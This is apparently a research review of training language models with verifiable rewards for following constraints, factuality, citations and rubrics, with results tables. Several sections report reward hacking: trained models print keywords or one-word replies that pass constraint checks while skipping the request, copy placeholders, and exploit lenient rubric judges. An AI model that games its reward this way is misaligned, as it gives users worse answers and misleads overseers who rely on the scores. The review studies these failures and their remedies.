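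Some of this drop in attention is expected because the weights always add up to 1. If a model spread its attention evenly over a 100-token prompt, each token would get 1%. After 400 tokens of reasoning, each would get 0.2%, whether or not it belonged to a constraint. Attention dropped further in the cases where reasoning made the response worse, which is more informative but only a correlation.

Senthil Kumar's analysis of the Qwen3 chains of thought suggests that a model can notice a constraint and still fail to follow it. The study used a model built to judge search results to score how relevant each passage of reasoning was to the constraint. The most relevant passage usually came in the first third of the reasoning, which is compatible with the constraint having less influence later. But for planning constraints, relevance was almost unrelated to whether the answer complied, and it was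 highest on average when the model failed with thinking on and passed with it off.

### Do the two goals compete?

Solving a problem and obeying instructions may compete for the same limited capacity. Fu and colleagues argue for such a trade-off partly because few responses were both correct and compliant. But for Qwen3-0.6B, we would expect few even without a trade-off. It solved 32% of the constrained problems and met all the constraints on 28%. If the two were unrelated, only 9% of responses would be both correct and compliant, while 23% would be correct but non-compliant and 19% compliant but incorrect.

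Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, designed a sharper test. They kept only the problems that a model had solved. For each one, they listed features of the model's answer, such as its length, its keywords or its use of two linear equations. They then gave the model the same problem with five of these features as constraints. Since the model's earlier answer already met them, the constraints shouldn't have made the problem harder.

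Even so, every model failed some problems it had solved before. Averaged over mathematics, coding and questions that combine several facts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 91.4% of its successes and Qwen3-32B kept 81.1%. GLM-Z1-32B had the worst single result, keeping 38.2% of its successes on coding.

Only part of this loss comes from the constraints. A model solves some problems partly by luck and may fail them on a second try when the wording changes slightly. Qi and colleagues tested this by rewording math problems to match the length of the constrained versions without adding constraints. Of the problems it had originally solved, Qwen2.5-7B solved 92.7% when they were reworded and 86.5% when they were constrained. Across the six models tested, the constraints accounted for 3 to 8 percentage points of the loss. Some of the remaining failures were errors of form, such as a correct answer with missing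 units, especially among models that reason at length.

In responses that got the problem wrong, Qi and colleagues found that the models attended more to the constraints, particularly towards the end, whereas Li and colleagues found less attention to the constraints in responses that broke one. Both results would make sense if more attention to the constraints meant less attention to the problem. A model that is already struggling may also look back at its instructions more often.

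Qi and colleagues tentatively suggest that RL on mathematics makes models more robust to constraints than distillation does. MathIF's results seem consistent with this. Adding constraints reduced the share of correct answers from 65% to 49% for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, but only from 53% to 52% for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B. However, the distilled model met all the constraints on 26% of the problems and Open-Reasoner-Zero on only 14%, so Open-Reasoner-Zero's accuracy may have fallen less because it ignored the constraints more often.

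Training a model on one skill can also undo another. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) trained models on one domain after another and found that RL on mathematics sharply reduced the chat performance they had just gained. A further stage on instruction-following then lowered both chat and mathematics performance. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), by contrast, argues that rewards for instructions, mathematics and code are mostly compatible, so a developer can train these skills in sequence, starting with the general ones. It predicts forgetting mainly where rewards conflict sharply, for example if one favors brief answers and another favors detailed steps.

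### Instructions about the reasoning itself

The remaining explanation is that following constraints earns no reward. This is true of ordinary mathematics training, but the problems usually come without user constraints, so the model isn't rewarded for breaking them either. The reward just doesn't preserve the skill as the rest of the model changes, which fits the small and inconsistent losses after RL.

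Constraint-following might suffer more in the chain of thought, because an outcome reward lets the model reason in whatever way leads to right answers. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether users can control the chain of thought. Each of 300 questions came with one of six rules, such as reasoning in a given language, in capital letters or without commas. The rule applied to the chain of thought in one condition, and to reasoning that the model wrote out in its visible response in the other.

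The six models followed the rule in 57.3% of visible responses but only 15.6% of chains of thought. The best model, a large Qwen3 model, followed it in 78.7% of visible responses and 25.0% of chains of thought. No model followed the rules about capital letters or JSON in its chain of thought. When asked to reason about 10 + 5 in fewer than five words, DeepSeek-R1 used up the limit by restating the instruction.

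Even these low figures include some accidental successes, because Kwon and colleagues set the word limits so that about a fifth of a model's ordinary chains of thought would already be short enough.

They suggest that RLVR may be the cause, since developers use it on a large scale and pay little attention to the wording of the reasoning. But they didn't test any model before and after such training, and one of the six was a distilled model. It is just as possible that the models never learned to apply instructions to their reasoning.

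Telling the models they had broken the rule and letting them try again raised their average score by 16.6 points, partly because the second chain of thought was often shorter. Supervised training on 238 corrected examples raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B from 11% to 27%, while its accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%. Training on more examples raised the score to 44% but reduced accuracy to 68%.

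A developer could instead reward reasoning that follows the rule, but *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) notes that if a chain of thought of several thousand words contains one forbidden comma, the reward penalizes all of it, including the parts that followed the rule. The paper proposes training on small edits to the model's own reasoning, so that the correction targets the part that broke the rule.

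## What happens when constraint-following gets its own checker?

Training on mathematics doesn't reward a model for obeying a user's constraints, but developers can add that reward, because RLVR works as well with constraints that code can check as it does with equations. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of such training. The trained models became much better at meeting constraints, but they sometimes met them without doing what the user had asked for.

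### From IFEval to IFBench

All the constraints in IFEval, the most popular test of constraint-following, come from 25 templates, such as a minimum number of words or a keyword that must appear a given number of times. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. Many developers train models for such tests on synthetic examples, and the examples for Nemotron-4 340B took their constraints from IFEval's own list. A model could therefore score well by learning those 25 rules without being able to follow a new one.

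To find out, Pyatkin and colleagues made IFBench, which has 58 new constraints. They collected some from people who use language models and wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying, keeping only those that a Python function could check. They then attached the constraints to unreleased requests from real chatbot users and had people confirm that each request and constraint made sense together. Among the resulting 300 prompts, one constraint requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, and another requires the response to contain two statements for every question.

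Leading models of the time did well on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval. They are probably right, but the gap alone doesn't prove it, because they also chose the new constraints to be challenging. One constraint, alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables, would be hard even for a model that hadn't been trained on IFEval.

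### How a constraint becomes a reward

For training, the researchers wrote another 29 constraints, called IFTrain, and used them together with IFEval's 25. They took ordinary instructions from Tulu 3's supervised training data and added one or more constraints to each, using a list of conflicts to avoid contradictory ones. The reward for a response is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, m_i\, w_i$$

where $v_i$ is the result of the check on constraint $i$, and the multiplier $m_i$ and weight $w_i$ set how much it counts. Suppose a user wants an explanation of photosynthesis in two paragraphs, with no exclamation marks and with the word "leaf" exactly three times. If each constraint counts for 1, a response that meets two of them earns 2. Some developers give no partial credit. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recent training recipe with its own stage for instruction-following, gives a positive reward only if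 a response meets every requirement.

Nothing in the formula depends on whether the explanation of photosynthesis is correct, or even whether there is one.

### What improved

Pyatkin and colleagues started from a version of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model that had been through preference training but not RLVR. The table compares that version with the finished Tulu 3 and with the model they trained on constraints. AlpacaEval tests general chat quality.

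| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| Finished Tulu 3 | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 |
| Trained on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |

The 19-point gain on IFBench shows that the training carried over to constraints outside the training set, though the gain varied by type of constraint. The score rose from 7.0% to 48.1% on constraints about words, but only from 45.3% to 53.1% on counting. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) likewise found the largest gains on constraints such as punctuation and length, and smaller gains on those that depend on knowledge, such as writing in a particular language.

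Some of IFBench's constraints also closely resemble constraints in IFTrain. One IFTrain constraint, which puts a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence, appears in IFBench almost word for word. Another requires one keyword once and a second keyword twice, and IFBench extends this pattern to four keywords. These overlaps probably don't explain the whole gain, but they make IFBench a somewhat easier test for a model trained on IFTrain.

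Variety in the training data helped. Models did best when training prompts had up to five or six constraints, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three and IFBench's at most two. Training on numerical ranges separate from the test's, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20, gave lower IFEval scores than training on the test's own range. Training on a wider range that included the test's did as well or better.

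The researchers also used the same prompts for preference training. They collected responses from five models and paired a response that met every constraint with one that broke at least one. Starting from the same Tulu 3 model, preference training reached 79.7% on IFEval and GRPO reached 89.7%. Their IFBench scores, 29.3% and 30.6%, were not meaningfully different, since a score near 30% on 300 prompts has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Reinforcement learning was therefore clearly better only on the constraints used in its training. It is unclear why GRPO scored only 30.6% on IFBench here but 44.6% in the main experiment.

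### Reasoning and constraints together

If reasoning and obedience were generally in conflict, a model trained to reason before answering should do worse on constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues trained three base models on constraints, using a template that told them to reason first, and compared them with instruction-tuned models from the same families, trained on constraints too. These are the scores after training:

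| Family | IFEval: base | IFEval: tuned | IFBench: base | IFBench: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 88.2 | 92.2 | 54.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 87.8 | 89.1 | 53.7 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 46.6 | 44.6 |

On IFBench, the base models were 8 to 10 points ahead in two families and 2 points ahead in the third, though the smaller lead could be due to chance. So a model can reason and still follow unfamiliar constraints if training rewards it for following constraints. This suggests that reasoning does not inevitably cause the losses seen after mathematics training.

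The comparison doesn't show that reasoning caused the lead, because the models differed in their earlier training as well as in the template. The tuned Qwen model also caught up when its training included conversations in which the user gets an answer and then asks for a rewrite that meets a constraint. It then scored 54.8% on ordinary IFBench prompts.

After training on constraints, the base Qwen model did badly at almost everything else, with 1.1% on AlpacaEval and 15.3% on GSM8K. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute this to its lack of earlier instruction tuning. That may not fully explain the result, since Li and Ng measured 65.2% on GSM8K for the same base model before any further training. The two teams may have prompted the model differently, but training on constraints may have made it worse at answering the question.

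Some evidence suggests that instruction-following and math skills can improve together. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on instruction-following prompts, with another model grading the responses against checklists. The trained model's score on MATH-500 rose by 2.0 to 2.6 points. The gain is small, but the score would have fallen if the two skills were in direct conflict.

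### Meeting the constraint and skipping the task

Pyatkin and colleagues' paper includes a prompt about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. The answer must have at least 972 words, highlight at least six sections, use the word "interview" five times and include four other keywords, such as "shoulder". The trained model repeatedly printed the keywords in bold and never mentioned flowers or prices.

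This is reward hacking, and it also affected ordinary chat. The model's score on AlpacaEval fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. AlpacaEval doesn't add IFBench's odd constraints to its requests, so those constraints can't have forced the model to write worse answers. The training set may have encouraged the habit directly, because three of the 29 IFTrain constraints tell the model to copy text instead of carrying out the request, which makes ignoring the task the correct response to those prompts.

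Repeating the training on other models gave similar results. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained the same Tulu 3 model and two small Qwen3 models on the training data released with IFBench, with thinking on and off for each Qwen3 model. Averaged over the five cases, the share of IFBench constraints met rose from 27.0% to 44.9%. A judging model also rated how well each response answered the request without the constraint, and the average rating fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

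In one example, a user asked the model what a Python function does and told it not to repeat any word more than five times. Before training, the model gave a good explanation that met the constraint. After training, it replied with one word, "config".

Training removed an answer that already earned full marks because a one-word answer earns them more reliably. Suppose a group of eight contains four one-word answers, which all pass, and four full explanations, one of which fails because it repeats a word too often. The mean reward is 7/8. Each passing answer is 0.125 above the mean and the failed explanation is 0.875 below it, so the differences add up to −0.5 for the explanations and +0.5 for the one-word answers. GRPO therefore shifts the model towards one-word answers, even though most of the explanations passed.

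Yoon and colleagues found that the quality rating fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model met the constraint both before and after training. A defender of the method could not explain this drop by saying that strange constraints make good answers harder to write, because the model had given better answers under the same constraints before training.

The training also did little for other kinds of constraints. On three benchmarks that use detailed criteria, including some about content, the trained models beat their starting models on only 14 of 45 measures. Six of those 14 came from one model, Qwen3-4B with thinking on, so the damage may be smaller for more capable models that reason. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) also found in *LIFT* that training on IFTrain barely helped on their benchmark, where each constraint usually applies to one section of a document and the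 sections must cover specified content.

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, tested for reward hacking with trap prompts. One prompt asks for a blog title inside double angle brackets and shows the format with the word "title" as a placeholder. A model that copies the placeholder instead of inventing a title passes the format check but falls into the trap. Adding a second model to judge whether the response fulfilled the user's intent cut the share of traps the model fell into from 14.5% to 7.6%. In a run where only scripts assigned the reward, the share rose as high as 65.7%. Yet a version without the intent judge scored 90.0% on IFEval, higher than any of the models they trained with it. Performance improved on the constraints that were checked, but failures moved to the part of the request that wasn't.

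### IFBench scores in 2026

IFBench went from difficult to nearly saturated within about a year. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026), which created the benchmark with the University of Washington, wrote in May 2026 that IFBench had not saturated. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its overall index because it no longer distinguished the leading models well enough. Its *IFBench Benchmark* lists Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9%.

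Models rank differently on constraint-following than on general ability. In Ai2's figures, Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of the overall index, but it and two other leading Claude models scored only 54% to 59% on IFBench. These scores may not mean the models are less useful. Among the frontier models Yoon and colleagues tested, those that met more IFBench constraints tended to answer the underlying requests less well. DeepSeek V4 Pro's response earned 9.33 out of 10 when the prompt asked only for an explanation. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the constraint check but was rated 2.00.

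The measurement exaggerates this pattern somewhat. Two IFBench constraints require the model not to answer the request, so a model that obeys them deserves full marks for the constraint but gets a low rating for its answer. Comparing finished models also doesn't show what caused the difference. Three pairs of OLMo 3 models from before and after RLVR are closer to a controlled test, and in all three the later model met more constraints and gave worse answers. But that training also included other tasks, so the constraint reward may not be the only cause.

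### Rewarding the answer as well

Pyatkin and colleagues' remedy is to add a general reward model, whose score is meant to reflect whether the response answers the prompt. If *V* is the reward from the constraint checks and *S* is the reward model's score, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

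They chose 7 because it was close to the reward model's average score. In the photosynthesis example, a good explanation that meets two of the three constraints earns 2 + 1 = 3. Meaningless text that meets all three should get a low score from the reward model and earn 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so it no longer outscores the good explanation. But a good explanation that meets none of the constraints still earns 0.

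With this reward, the model scored 31.6% on AlpacaEval, 86.1% on IFEval and 30% on IFBench. It kept most of its chat quality and almost half of the gain on IFEval, but less than a quarter of the gain on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues describe its instruction-following as slightly lower, which understates the drop from 44.6% to 30% on the new constraints in IFBench. The reward model may not be the only cause, since GRPO without it also reached only about 30% in the comparison with preference training.

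Goldstein and colleagues object that a general quality score doesn't separate doing the task from meeting the constraints. Yoon and colleagues avoid a separate scoring model. Their method, CALIF, uses a frozen copy of the starting model to calculate how probable the response would be without the constraints in the request. The word "config" would be an improbable reply to a request for an explanation, so it gets no bonus.

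Rewarding probability directly failed because repetitive text is also highly probable. The smallest Qwen model's average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91. CALIF therefore sets two limits for each prompt, based on the starting model's answers with and without the constraints. A response between the limits earns a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint. A response below the lower limit earns only the ordinary constraint reward, and one above the upper limit earns nothing.

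Across the five cases, CALIF raised the share of constraints met from 27.0% to 34.6% and left the quality rating almost unchanged, at 4.6. This gain was less than half of that from the plain constraint reward, but the models trained with CALIF beat their starting models on 40 of the 45 broader measures. Strengthening the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model worked less well. When the penalty was strong enough to preserve the smallest model's quality rating, the share of constraints that model met rose by less than one percentage point.

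## Can judges, retrieval and rubrics stand in for a checker?

A short program can count the words in a biography, but it can't check whether the biography is true or its tone respectful. For tasks like this, developers use a language model as the grader. Some have it compare the response with web pages, and others have it score the response against written criteria. The rest of the training usually stays the same.

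### Rewarding true statements in long answers

A question such as "Who was Rosalind Franklin?" has no single reference answer, and a reply may contain dozens of claims. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) graded such replies with VeriScore, an existing method in which language models split a reply into claims and decide whether web search results support each one. VeriScore normally takes about two minutes per reply, so they cut this to less than five seconds to use it during training.

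The simplest reward is precision, the share of claims that are supported. One version is F/(T + 1), where T is the number of claims in a reply and F is the number supported. A reply with 50 claims, 40 of them supported, earns 40/51, or 0.78. A reply with five claims, all supported, earns 5/6, or 0.83, so the reward can favor saying less.

A bonus for detail, λ log(1 + F), can offset this. With λ = 0.1, the long reply earns about 1.16 and the short one 1.01. But a model can then raise its score with true statements that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney and continued with many correct facts about immigration law. The full reward therefore has a third term for relevance:

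$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, w$$

Here w is 1 if a judging model prefers the reply to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering, first with supervised training on its own most accurate replies and then with GRPO. They tested it on six sets of questions, and the table gives the averages. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's reply to the starting model's.

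| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per reply | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The abstract of *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (ICML 2026) describes a reward for precision, detail and relevance. However, its headline figures, a hallucination rate 23.1 points lower and 23% more detail, come from the model trained on precision and relevance alone. Rewarding only precision didn't make replies less detailed in this experiment, since the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. It did lower the win rate, which the researchers attribute to less relevant facts.

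Reinforcement learning also accounts for only about half of the improvement. The supervised stage had already raised precision to 55.9%, though it cut the number of supported claims to 17.5. GRPO then added 12 points of precision and raised the number of supported claims above its original level.

The test also used VeriScore, though with different models to extract and check the claims, so some of the gain could come from learning what VeriScore accepts. Nobody checked the replies by hand. VeriScore also counts a true claim as unsupported if the search finds no evidence for it, and precision doesn't measure whether a reply leaves out important facts.

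The same tests bear on the dispute about DeepSeek-R1. Its precision was 44.7%, against 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and it made fewer supported claims per reply (27.0 against 30.7). R1's tendency to attempt more short questions can't explain these results, though this is again a comparison of finished models.

### Penalizing contradictions

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. A judging model checks the whole response against retrieved web pages and gives it 1 if it finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise. The table compares the effect of this reward on Qwen3-8B with that of two others. False claims are shown as a percentage of all claims in long answers, and wrong answers as a percentage of all short questions.

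| Reward | False claims | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Judge's rating of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| No contradictions | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

Rewarding the model for a judge's general impression made its long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error in a response raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 on a 0-to-10 scale, which suggests that the rating depended far more on thoroughness than on accuracy.

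The all-or-nothing reward strongly favors short answers. If each claim has a 5% chance of contradicting the pages, an answer with 30 claims passes 21% of the time and one with 10 claims passes 60% of the time. After training, the average number of claims in the model's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost everything it dropped was false.

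"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it always gets a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer. Only the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model encourages it to answer, and when the researchers set that penalty too low in one experiment, the model wrote very short, uninformative replies. With a suitable penalty, wrong answers on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, fell from 71% to 27%, while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%.

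The researchers also stopped training if the score on any of their general benchmarks fell by more than 10%, which helps explain why the model kept its other skills. The VeriScore model lost over a fifth of its AlpacaEval score, so this rule evidently didn't protect it in the same way, and the comparison may be somewhat unfair to VeriScore.

A reward for avoiding contradictions also misses some fabrications that VeriScore would penalize. If a biography invents a childhood friend and none of the retrieved pages mention the person's childhood, nothing contradicts the invention and the response receives the full reward.

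*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead prepares a list of facts for each question before training. It adds a preference reward for readability and a penalty for length, which is another sign that a factual reward is not enough on its own.

### Facts in the reasoning

KnowRL, the method of Ren and colleagues, checks the facts in a model's chain of thought, as Li and Ng's step-wise reward does. GPT-4o-mini splits the reasoning into facts, and a smaller model decides whether Wikipedia supports each one. A correct final answer earns 2. A wrong one earns

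$$-1 + \min\left(\frac{n}{15},\ 1\right)$$

where n is the number of supported facts. Responses also gain or lose 1 for their format.

The facts therefore affect the reward only if the final answer is wrong. A response that calls Freddie Mercury a drummer but gets the year of his death right still earns full marks, as it would with an outcome reward. The formula also counts true facts without subtracting false ones, so a wrong answer with 15 true statements and 15 invented ones gets the maximum for its reasoning.

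The gains were small. This table gives two models' scores before training, after supervised training on R1's reasoning, and after KnowRL. The TruthfulQA score measures how closely an answer's wording overlaps with reference answers, which is a crude test of truth.

| Model and stage | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B, before | 1.9% | 11.2% | 33.1 |
| Supervised | 4.1% | 12.7% | 37.1 |
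| KnowRL | 4.6% | 13.9% | 38.2 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B, before | 5.2% | 13.3% | 34.4 |
| Supervised | 4.9% | 14.9% | 38.4 |
| KnowRL | 4.6% | 16.2% | 37.7 |

Most of the improvement was already there after supervised training. KnowRL begins with a supervised stage, and when Ren and colleagues skipped it, the distilled model performed about as well as it had before training. They also trained a version of the distilled model with the supervised stage but without the factual reward. Its scores were within about half a point of the full method's on all three tests, so there is little evidence that checking the facts helped much.

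### Citations that exist

A program can check whether a reference exists by searching a database, without a judge. In *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a student project at Stanford, Goyal trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO to cite real papers when answering medical questions. A program looked up each reference in two scholarly indexes. The reward was the number of real references minus twice the number of fabricated ones, divided by the total, with a small deduction for sentences that cited nothing. A response without references scored −1.

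On 40 held-out questions, the share of fabricated references fell only from 85.5% to 76.7%, then rose slightly with further training. The average response had 7.2 references before training, about 1.1 of them real, and 7.7 afterwards, about 1.8 of them real.

The reward can still favor citing nothing. A response without references scores −1, while one with references scores about 3v − 2, where v is the share of them that are real. Citing therefore scores higher only if v is above a third. The trained model's share was 23%, so it would have scored higher by leaving its references out. It presumably kept citing because it almost never omitted references during training.

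The model also included DOIs, the standard identifiers for papers, in fewer of its references, down from 54% to 14%. A wrong DOI could make the program reject a real paper, so omitting DOIs may account for some of the gain.

A real citation can still fail to support its claim. Goyal's program never reads the cited paper, and on one niche question the trained model shifted towards citing famous papers on other topics. That might be worse for a reader than a fabricated reference, because a quick search would expose the fabrication, while the reader has to open a real paper to find that it doesn't support the claim.

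### Constraints that need a judge

Judges can also grade soft constraints, the ones that depend on meaning, such as a polite tone. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to check constraints on length, format and keywords, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B to check the soft ones. Each gives 1 if the response meets all the constraints it checks and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average of the two scores. A response with the right length but the wrong tone therefore earns 0.5.

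Peng and colleagues wrote the constraints by giving another model existing responses and asking it what requirements each one already satisfied. This mostly avoids unrealistic or contradictory requests, because at least one response is known to meet them. The resulting 22,000 prompts average 6.2 constraints each.

The first test gave the graders pairs of responses, one of which followed the instructions better. When the responses differed on a soft constraint, QwQ identified the better one 48.1% of the time and programs alone 13.2%. When they differed on a hard constraint, QwQ was right 31.5% of the time and programs 60.6%. Scores below 50% on a two-way choice suggest that ties counted as errors. Even so, a judge that identifies the better response only about half the time is a weak replacement for a checker.

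Training with this reward still worked well. Peng and colleagues started from a version of Tulu 3 that had been through supervised training only.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 68.4% | 84.5% |
| FollowBench (includes style and content) | 62.0% | 68.6% |
| SysBench (standing instructions from a developer) | 33.2% | 54.7% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 7.9% | 22.0% |
| GSM8K | 78.8% | 83.4% |

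Chat quality rose here but fell when Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded only code-checkable constraints. The soft constraints may have prevented a similar drop, since a response of repeated keywords would fail most of them. But the two experiments aren't directly comparable, because this model started with a very low AlpacaEval score and had more room to improve. A distilled Qwen model trained the same way fell from 16.6% to 15.5%.

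VerIF grades a response only on the listed constraints. If the response has the required length, style and content, a false statement in it does not lower its score unless a constraint rules that statement out.

### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric extends the same idea from constraints to the whole response. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, based on a reference answer. Each criterion has a label that sets its weight: 1.0 if essential, 0.7 if important, 0.3 if optional and 0.9 if it describes a pitfall to avoid. In the explicit version, GPT-4o-mini decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria.

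Suppose a patient asks for an explanation, in plain language, of why antibiotics won't help with a cold. "In plain language" is a soft constraint. Response A says, "Colds are viral upper respiratory infections, and antibiotics have no antiviral activity." Response B says, "Antibiotics only kill bacteria, so they won't make you better." A rubric with three items might score them like this:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
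|---|---|---|---|
| States that viruses cause colds and antibiotics don't work on viruses | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Avoids or explains medical terms | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Doesn't suggest taking leftover antibiotics just in case | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

A scores (1.0 + 0.9)/2.6 = 0.73 and B scores (0.7 + 0.9)/2.6 = 0.62. These scores depend heavily on the weights, and the two responses would tie if plain language had the same weight as the fact about viruses.

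Gunjal and colleagues also tried an implicit version, in which the judge reads the rubric and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. This worked slightly better. They compared it with other rewards by training Qwen2.5-7B on part of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and testing it on 1,000 other conversations:

| What the judge had | HealthBench score |
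|---|---|
| Only the question and response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

Rubrics clearly helped, but so did reference answers. Giving the judge a reference answer and no rubric worked almost as well as giving it a rubric written without a reference answer. Good reference answers take expertise to write, so the best version of the method still needs experts.

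GPT-4o-mini graded answers both during training and in the final test on HealthBench, so a model could do well on the test by learning what that grader scores highly. The result on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, is less open to this objection because answers are scored by matching them to the correct choice. The rubric method beat direct ratings by up to 7% in relative terms on GPQA, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

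*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses checklists to grade responses to ordinary chatbot requests. To write a checklist, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model reads several responses of varying quality, lists the ways a response could fail, and weights each item from 0 to 100. To grade a response, the same model scores every item 25 times and takes the average. If a program can test an item, the average also includes the program's result. The weighted scores determine which of two responses is better, and the model being trained learns from those pairs. This is preference training, so the results don't show how checklists would perform as a reward in RLVR.

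Training with checklists improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct modestly on all five benchmarks. Its score on InFoBench, which tests detailed instructions, rose from 78.1% to 84.1%, and the share of FollowBench prompts with every constraint met rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. Using the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist lowered both scores, so the gains came from the checklist. One ordinary reward model did better on general chat, raising AlpacaEval to 44.8% compared with 36.2% for checklists, but it made Qwen worse at following constraints.

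One case shows why separate questions help. When grading Spanish translations of "Hello how are you doing?", the judge without a checklist gave 100 out of 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of fragments in several languages. With the checklist, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0. The program meant to test for Spanish gave both 100.

In early experiments, the models also learned to describe what a response would contain instead of writing it. The researchers fixed this by adding to every checklist a requirement that the response address the request directly. All of these lists improve in roughly this way, after someone notices a problem.

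Rubrics can supplement a checker as well as replace one. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), some researchers use them on mathematics problems to penalize faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

### Training against the judge's mistakes

In the antibiotics example, suppose the judge credits response B with the missing statement about viruses, because anyone who knows that antibiotics kill only bacteria can infer it. B then earns 1.00 and beats A, and the update makes the incomplete answer more likely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. Noise tends to cancel out over many responses, but the effect of a bias accumulates during training because it pushes in the same direction every time.

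Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific rubrics with one of two judges, the cheap GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they asked a panel of three leading models whether the responses met the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit. The table gives the share that all three rejected.

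| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% at first, 65% later | 63% at first, 75% later |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini had seemed a much better judge than this, wrongly crediting about 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the scientific ones. The share is higher among new credits because training reinforces whatever the judge accepts. Part of the rise may also occur because, once a model has made most of the real improvements it can, errors make up a larger share of its new credits even if there are no more of them than before.

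But the responses did get worse. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Gunjal and colleagues also used the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which makes their HealthBench results harder to trust than their GPQA results.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, and GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response implied or left out, as with response B. In the remaining 29%, the response was about the right topic but didn't make the required point.

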